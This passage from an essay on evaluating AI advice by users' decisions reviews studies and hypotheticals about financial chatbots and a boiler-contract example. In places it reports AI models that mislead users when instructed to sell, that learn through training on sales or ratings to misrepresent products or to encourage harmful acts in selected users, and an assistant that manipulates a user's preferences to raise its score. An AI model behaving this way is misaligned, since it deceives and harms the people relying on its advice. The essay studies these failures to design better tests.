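| Financial adviser by profession | 82.2% | 38.4% |

With no advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund, so the chatbot could help many people or mislead even more, depending on its instructions. The model could easily have given good advice, because when the researchers asked it in a separate test which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. A correctness score based on that test would have been almost perfect, but would have given no warning of what the model would tell people once someone had instructed it to sell.

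People using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Knowing this made no detectable difference. The disclosure was weak, since it didn't tell them which fund paid the bonus or that the chatbot had instructions to promote one. But Greubel and colleagues cite another recent experiment in which explicitly labelling products as sponsored didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's influence either.

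The professional advisers were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund, but their results are less certain because only 200 people talked to one. The chatbot's advantage over the other participants is clearer. Longer conversations don't explain it, since most people sent only one message whether their adviser was the chatbot or another participant. The chatbot and the participants gave a clear recommendation about equally often. Advisers who gave one were about 35 percentage points more likely to get their fund chosen, whichever fund it was, though the researchers didn't assign advisers to be clear or vague.

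### What investors did with their own money

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) followed real portfolios on an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link what investors asked the assistant to what they then bought and sold. Investors began using it at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes in users' portfolios with changes in the portfolios of investors who hadn't yet started.

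After people adopted the assistant, their investment in index funds relative to individual shares rose by 7.6 percentage points. Someone who holds only a few shares takes a risk she could avoid by spreading her money more widely, so she could expect a higher return for the same overall risk. The expected return that people gave up this way fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, or $215 on a portfolio of $50,000, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios.

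The measure is based on expected returns, so it reflects the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. Its standard comes from portfolio theory, not from investors' reported satisfaction.

The assistant was not assigned at random, which weakens the evidence. Someone who has just decided to sort out her finances may start using it and buy index funds in the same month, but she might have bought the funds without it. Investors on this kind of platform may also differ from people who ask a general chatbot about their savings. Still, the result is some evidence that ordinary AI advice, from an assistant not instructed to sell anything, can improve real choices.

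### From uptake to welfare

In the fund experiment, the same willingness to follow a chatbot produced both the best and the worst results. Whether uptake improves decisions therefore depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose the chatbot promotes the better fund with probability q. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund changes by

23.5q − 29.3(1 − q)

percentage points. This is positive only if q is more than about 55%. If the chatbot is right half the time, as it was by design in the experiment, people do about 3 points worse than if they had never asked. If it recommended the fund it thought was better, and people found this equally convincing, they would do about 23 points better.

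The 55% figure averages over people who needed help to very different degrees. Those who invested at least 67 units per period should have chosen the fund with the lower management fee, and 87.7% did so without advice, perhaps because a low fee looks cheap. The neutral chatbot raised that share to 95.0% when it promoted the better fund and cut it to 48.4% when it promoted the worse one. For this group, advice has to be right about 84% of the time to be better than none.

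Those who invested less should have chosen the other fund, but only 28.1% did so without help. Correct advice from the chatbot raised this to 74.4%, and wrong advice cut it to 15.8%, so advice that was right only 21% of the time would have done them no harm on average. How accurate an adviser needs to be therefore depends on how well its users would choose without it, which a test of the adviser alone can't measure.

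A better decision may also matter very little. In the fund experiment, choosing the wrong fund cost someone who invested 45 units per period about 4 pence on average, and someone investing 100 units about 6 pence. With so little at stake, people may have sensibly followed the chatbot's advice instead of working out the fees, and they might check more carefully with their own pension. If people made the same percentage of mistakes with real savings, the losses, compounded over 30 years, would be large.

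Welfare is harder to measure than the quality of a choice, because the benefit of a better choice may be small, come late or depend on luck. Talking a problem over can also make people feel better or worse without changing what they do. Suppose an assistant persuades the homeowner's sister to buy the boiler contract, which is the better decision. In most winters she gets nothing back for her $300, and a survey of her well-being in spring would be more likely to detect her annoyance than her gain.

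## A test that rewards commitment without rewarding overconfidence

If a developer trains an assistant to change people's decisions, it may learn to sound surer than it should. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The assistant's score rises when people follow its advice.
2. People are more likely to follow advice that sounds confident.
3. Training strengthens whatever raises the score.

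If all three are true, training will make the assistant sound more confident whether or not it knows more.

### Testing the premises

If advice is scored by uptake, the score rises by definition when people follow it. *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), for example, proposes judging AI-written text by how readers react, as a crowdfunding appeal is judged by its donations. Decision value, by contrast, falls when people follow bad advice.

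The evidence that people follow confident advice is mixed. In the fund experiment, advisers who made a clear recommendation got their way much more often, but the researchers hadn't assigned clarity at random. Gaertig and Simmons found that people were slightly more willing to follow a forecast that came with a range.

People may respond more to a large number of facts than to a confident tone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive. When told to provide facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer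 than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. So a model rewarded for persuasion might overclaim by adding doubtful facts, even if its tone stayed the same.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides direct evidence that training can have this effect. The researchers had two small open models write sales pitches for real products. Another language model played customers who chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. After one version of the training, the Llama model won 56% of its contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them 520 times out of 925.

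These increases are small, and more dishonesty didn't always lead to better sales. After one kind of training, the other model, Qwen, misrepresented products 1.4% of the time instead of 0.9%, but hardly sold any better.

Training on users' ratings can make advice worse too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on approval from simulated users. Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the harms. The researchers concede that this setup was unrealistic. In another setup, where users wanted to talk through personal problems, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were just 2% of users. It behaved properly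 with everyone else, so the problem would hardly have affected an average score.

But training a model on the effects of its advice doesn't have to make it overclaim. Band and colleagues rewarded a model based on its readers' forecasts, and it became better calibrated because unjustified certainty lowered its reward.

The argument is therefore a sound objection to scores based on uptake, sales or ratings, but not to a score that penalizes the assistant for the harm its advice does.

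### Four answers to one question

This reply is correct but incomplete, because a false claim can lead to a good decision. Suppose the homeowner's sister and the neighbour both ask about the $300 contract. Each has a 30% chance of a breakdown and would go without the contract out of habit. A breakdown would cost her $1,500 and him $600. The table shows what each gains on average from four possible answers. The last column shows what happens if the sister hears the answer and then learns that the price has risen to $900.

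| Answer | Sister, $300 contract | Neighbour, $300 contract | Sister, price now $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on your circumstances." | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| "Buy it." | $150 | −$120 | $0 |
| "There's a 30% chance it will fail, so buy it if a repair would cost you over $1,000." | $150 | $0 | $0 |
| "It will certainly fail, so buy it." | $150 | −$120 | −$450 |

"Buy it" was advice about a $300 contract, so when the price rises to $900 she goes back to her habit. If she knows the chance of failure is 30%, she can work out that her expected bill is $450 and turn the contract down. If she believes the boiler is certain to fail, she buys it to avoid a $1,500 bill and is $450 worse off on average.

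A tester who looked only at the sister's $300 contract would give the last three answers the same score. The false claim does no harm there because buying is also the better choice given the true facts.

The tester can expose overconfidence by varying the price. Suppose the prices are spread evenly from $0 to $1,500. If the sister believes the true figure of 30%, she buys whenever the price is below $450 and gains $67.50 on average. If she believes a breakdown is certain, she buys at every price and loses $300 on average. The difference, $367.50, is half of $1,500 times the squared error in her probability, (1 − 0.3)², as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score.

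Milder exaggeration is harder to catch. If the assistant says 40%, she makes a mistake only at prices between $450 and $600, which costs her an average of $7.50 over the whole range. A test with prices of $300 and $900 would miss this, so the tester should include many cases close to the point where the right choice changes.

Even then, a score based only on decisions can reward a false statement if people discount what they hear. The homeowner in the earlier example moved only 40% of the way from her own estimate of 10% towards the inspector's figure. If an assistant told her 60%, she would end up at the true risk of 30% and make the right choice at every price. The score would then favour an assistant that stated double the true risk, which would mislead anyone who fully believed it.

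An honest assistant can instead deal with her doubts by recommending the contract outright while still putting the chance at 30%. She can follow that recommendation without fully accepting the figure. But to make sure the assistant does this instead of exaggerating, the tester has to check what it says as well as what she does.

### A fully specified decision

The test needs decisions that have a right answer. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) lists what the researcher must define for this: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information people receive and how it relates to the states, and a rule that scores each action in each state. Participants must also know enough for a perfectly rational person in their place to identify the best choice.

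In one of their examples, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They know that it is right 80% of the time and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't know how often flights are delayed. Without that rate, they can't work out how much to trust the AI, yet a researcher might conclude that they trust it too much if they follow many wrong predictions. Similarly, a flag from adviser A means a 77% chance of a breakdown if 30% of boilers fail, but only about 30% if 5% of boilers fail.

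Many experiments don't meet this standard. Jessica Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, and only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Some researchers leave details out to make the task more realistic. In a blog post about the paper, Hullman objects that participants then fill the gaps with their own guesses, so the researcher doesn't know what problem each participant was trying to solve.

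Researchers must also use the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge them. If people lose 50 cents for every mistake, but the researchers later count a missed delay as worse than a missed flight, sensible choices will look like errors.

A fully specified decision also lets the tester find out where the value of advice was lost. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of loss, which in the boiler case would be:

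- *Prior loss*: the homeowner starts with the wrong general odds.
- *Receiver loss*: she misreads the adviser's report.
- *Updating loss*: she understands the report but combines it badly with the general odds.
- *Optimization loss*: she has the right probability but picks the wrong option.

A clear recommendation mainly prevents optimization loss, because the user doesn't have to turn a probability into a choice herself. If most users' mistakes come from misreading the report, making the assistant more decisive won't help them much.

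### Whose costs, and compared with what

The test has to weigh outcomes as the user would. The tester can assign these weights to invented users, and can set paid participants' payments to match the assigned weights. For real decisions, the tester should ask people, before they see any advice, how they would trade one outcome off against another.

When people can't agree on the right utilities, Hullman's *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* recommends looking at results across a class of utility functions, or comparing a few plausible ones. A tester could run the boiler case for people who count a surprise bill as one, two or three times as bad as a planned expense, and report at which of these weights each assistant's advice stops helping.

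The test also needs a group that gets no advice. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested language models that received directions while navigating a grid. On two maps, the models reached the goal 78.8% of the time with helpful directions and 3.8% of the time with misleading ones. These figures don't show how much either kind of advice changed the success rate, because no model navigated those maps without directions. In a later experiment with 96 maps, some models did navigate without directions. Compared with that baseline, misleading directions cut success by 18.75 percentage points for one model and 13.54 for another, even though the models could see the whole map and where the rewards were.

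The baseline can also show when advice isn't worth having. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a software agent uses a version of the earlier value-of-information rule to decide whether a language model's advice is worth requesting.

The users in a test should have different habits. If they would all skip a contract they should buy, an assistant could score well by urging everyone to act. Some should already be planning to do the right thing, and others should be about to buy something they don't need.

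### When the assistant should say nothing

In some cases the best advice should be to leave the decision alone. Suppose an owner says, "An inspector gave me his report yesterday, and I'm going to do what it says. Should I buy the contract?" The inspector is adviser A. The owner doesn't say what the inspector found, and the assistant knows only the general odds.

The right answer is to follow the report, or to ask what it says, even though buying looks right on those odds. For the 69% of owners who will have an all-clear from A, the expected bill is only $130, so telling them to buy costs them $170 each. An assistant that says "buy" to everyone in this position therefore costs owners $117 on average, which is the whole value of the inspection.

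Cases like this penalise an assistant that always takes a position, while cases like the sister's give no credit to one that never does. The penalty comes from the user's stakes, so the tester doesn't need to choose a confidence threshold, as they would with the penalty for wrong answers described earlier. The tester should report results for the two kinds of case separately, since an average could hide the fact that an assistant recommends "buy" to everyone.

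### Checking the words as well as the choice

A tester who has specified the decision knows the true probabilities for every option, so they can check the assistant's figures with a proper scoring rule without rewarding predictable options. They can check the tradeoff statement with the arithmetic and changed inputs described earlier.

Adding these marks to the decision score would be a mistake, because an assistant could then make up for a false claim by persuading enough people to buy, or collect marks for true statements that nobody needs. A better rule would give no credit for a good decision if the answer contains a false claim that could change the user's choice at some of the stakes tested. An answer containing "It will certainly fail" would get no credit under this rule, but one with a wrong date for a pump replacement might still get credit.

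### Attempts so far

A few researchers have scored texts by the decisions people make after reading them. In *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) had three people and three language models read daily reports on the Taiwanese stock market and pick shares to buy or sell. Some reports were transcripts from professional financial news channels, and GPT-4o wrote the others. A "buy" was correct if the price rose by more than 0.55%, and a "sell" if it fell by more than 0.50%.

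All six investors did best with one of the AI-written versions of the morning reports. For the closing reports, the language models did best with the journalists' versions, while the people did best with AI-written ones. One person's accuracy was 42% with the journalists' closing reports and 75% with one kind of AI report.

The study has no group that traded without a report, so it can't show whether any of the reports helped. Investors also chose how many shares to pick, and choosing a few promising shares is easier than choosing many. The language models made an average of 13.2 purchases after a journalist's morning report but only 3.9 after one kind of AI report. Since the score counts only right and wrong picks, a large loss counts the same as a small one.

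Takayanagi, Goldsack and colleagues (2025) ran a larger competition, described in *Earnings2Insights*, in which twelve teams built AI systems that wrote investment reports from companies' calls with investors. About 200 people read the reports and chose to buy, sell or stay neutral. They and an AI judge also rated the reports for clarity, logic, persuasiveness, readability and usefulness. The table shows four of the teams.

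| Team | Correct decisions | Rank on decisions | Rank on readers' ratings | Rank on AI judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKE | 58.1% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| DataLovers | 57.9% | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| LangKG | 51.8% | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| SI4Fin | 51.5% | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that ratings are a poor guide to how well a report supports decisions. They may be right, but luck could explain much of the result. Each team's score came from 192 judgements about share prices, so chance alone would give the teams' scores a standard deviation of roughly 3 or 4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 3.8. The ranking on decisions might be quite different if the teams competed again.

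The competition also excluded neutral choices from its accuracy scores, so a report earned nothing for persuading a reader not to trade on weak evidence. Like the Taiwanese study, it had no comparison group without reports. The organisers said that part of the task was to persuade investors to act, and several teams advertised their reports as persuasive. A boiler test with these rules would count the sister's purchase but not another owner's sensible decision to change nothing.

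### People or simulated users

Huang and colleagues suggest using language models as standard test readers because people differ in experience and attitude to risk, while a model can give the same answer every time. Simulated users are also cheap enough to test by the thousands with different stakes. A tester can expose them to harmful advice without hurting anyone and show them the results immediately, as in the hindsight training described earlier.

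But their own results are a reason for caution. A tester who used only language models would have chosen the journalists' closing reports, which were not the best for any of the three people. The simulated patients in an earlier section were also poor substitutes for real ones.

Simulation has worked better when the reader's task was simple. Band and colleagues trained their model with a simulated reader, and when they tested it with people, the people's forecasts also became better calibrated. They had told readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text, so readers only had to find the possible answers and how likely each was. A real user also has to decide what to tell the assistant and whether to believe its answer.

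Asking people which assistant they trust doesn't reliably show which one helps them decide well, either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether plates of food contained more than a given share of fat. A simulated AI explained its answers with either pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients. People were better at spotting the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. Other participants, who only had to predict the AI's answer, preferred the similar plates, so this easier task didn't show which explanation people would prefer when making their own decisions.

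Testers should use simulated users for the full range of stakes and real people for a random sample of the same cases. If the two groups' choices lead to different rankings of the assistants, testers should use the ranking from the real people. They should still score those people's choices by expected utility, since scoring by outcomes would add the luck that makes the investment studies hard to interpret.

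### Advice that changes what people want

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the user's preferences. Suppose the sister's contract costs $500 and her expected repair bill without it is $450, so buying it would leave her $50 worse off. The assistant tells her frightening stories about debt until she counts a surprise bill as twice as bad as a planned expense. Going without the contract now seems as bad to her as losing $900, so the advice to buy it scores as a $400 gain by her new preferences, even though it is a $50 loss by her original ones.

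This could last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained. The knee experiment showed that even a random recommendation can shift people's attitudes to a treatment.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and finds faults in all of them. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. A system that maximises his total score, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

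Judging everything by a person's original preferences isn't safe either. If someone starts therapy believing that his unhealthy habits of thought are fine, a chatbot that serves his original preferences will keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

One of their proposals is to accept influence only if it is *unambiguously desirable*. A policy π passes if

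EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where θ is any set of preferences the person might come to have, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Persuading the sister to buy the $500 contract fails this test because her original preferences count against it. Recommending the $300 contract passes, since she gains $150 by her original preferences and $600 by her new ones.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too strict, and that sometimes the only way to pass is to do nothing. A doctor who persuades a smoker to stop would fail if the smoker originally preferred to keep smoking. If I relied on this test, I would be too quick to treat every change of mind as manipulation.

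A tester could record people's preferences before and after the advice and calculate the gain under each set. If the assistant looks good only by the later preferences, that is a warning sign, and someone should read the conversations to see how the assistant changed people's preferences. Tests with simulated users will miss this problem if the tester fixes the users' utilities in advance, because frightening talk can't then change them.

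### One mistake, many people

An average score also doesn't measure whether mistakes happen together. Suppose 1,000 owners of the same boiler each consult a different inspector, and each inspector independently has a 10% chance of giving the wrong advice. About 100 owners will get wrong advice, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Now suppose they all ask one assistant, which has a 10% chance of being wrong about that model of boiler. Usually nobody will get wrong advice, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 owners will.

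The average loss per owner and the assistant's expected score are the same. But if 1,000 uncovered boilers fail in the same cold week, there may not be enough repairers, and each breakdown will then cost more than the figure used in the test.

There are hints that AI advice could push many people in the same direction. In the Taiwanese study, people made an average of 1.36 decisions to sell after a journalist's morning report, but only 0.56 or 0.96 after the two kinds of AI report. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI-written text may favour good news. The study had only three investors, so this is weak evidence, but slight optimism shared by millions of readers could matter more than one analyst's large error.

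Consulting several models may not help much if they share the same habits. When Satla and Nagaraj asked 43 model versions for a random whole number from 1 to 10, 38 chose 7 most often. This shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to the question, although preferring a number isn't a mistake in advice.

A shared adviser has advantages too. If one assistant is wrong about a pump, its developer can correct the mistake for everyone, while 1,000 inspectors would each have to learn of it. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time also does half as much harm on average as inspectors who are wrong 10% of the time. A tester can measure the remaining risk by grouping cases that depend on the same fact and reporting the total loss if the assistant gets that fact wrong.

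### Deciding without the adviser

People who always ask an assistant may get worse at deciding for themselves, or stop noticing its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. If their answer differed from the AI's, they had a reason to think about why.

Asking for a preliminary decision would also give the tester a baseline for each person. But it takes time, which matters for small decisions, and people who have already committed to a decision may give good advice too little weight. The tester could ask only some participants to decide first, then compare their results with the others'.

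To find out whether advice weakens people's judgement, the tester would have to test them without the assistant. Suppose that a year later, participants can pay $100 for a contract on a fridge that has a 10% chance of needing a $600 repair. The expected bill is $60, so they should decline. Someone who remembers only "buy the contract" may pay the $100, while someone whose assistant explained the reversal point may remember to multiply the repair bill by the chance of a breakdown, and save an average of $40. The trials of AI advice in the previous section didn't test people on such later decisions, so they can't show whether explaining advice leaves people better at choosing alone.
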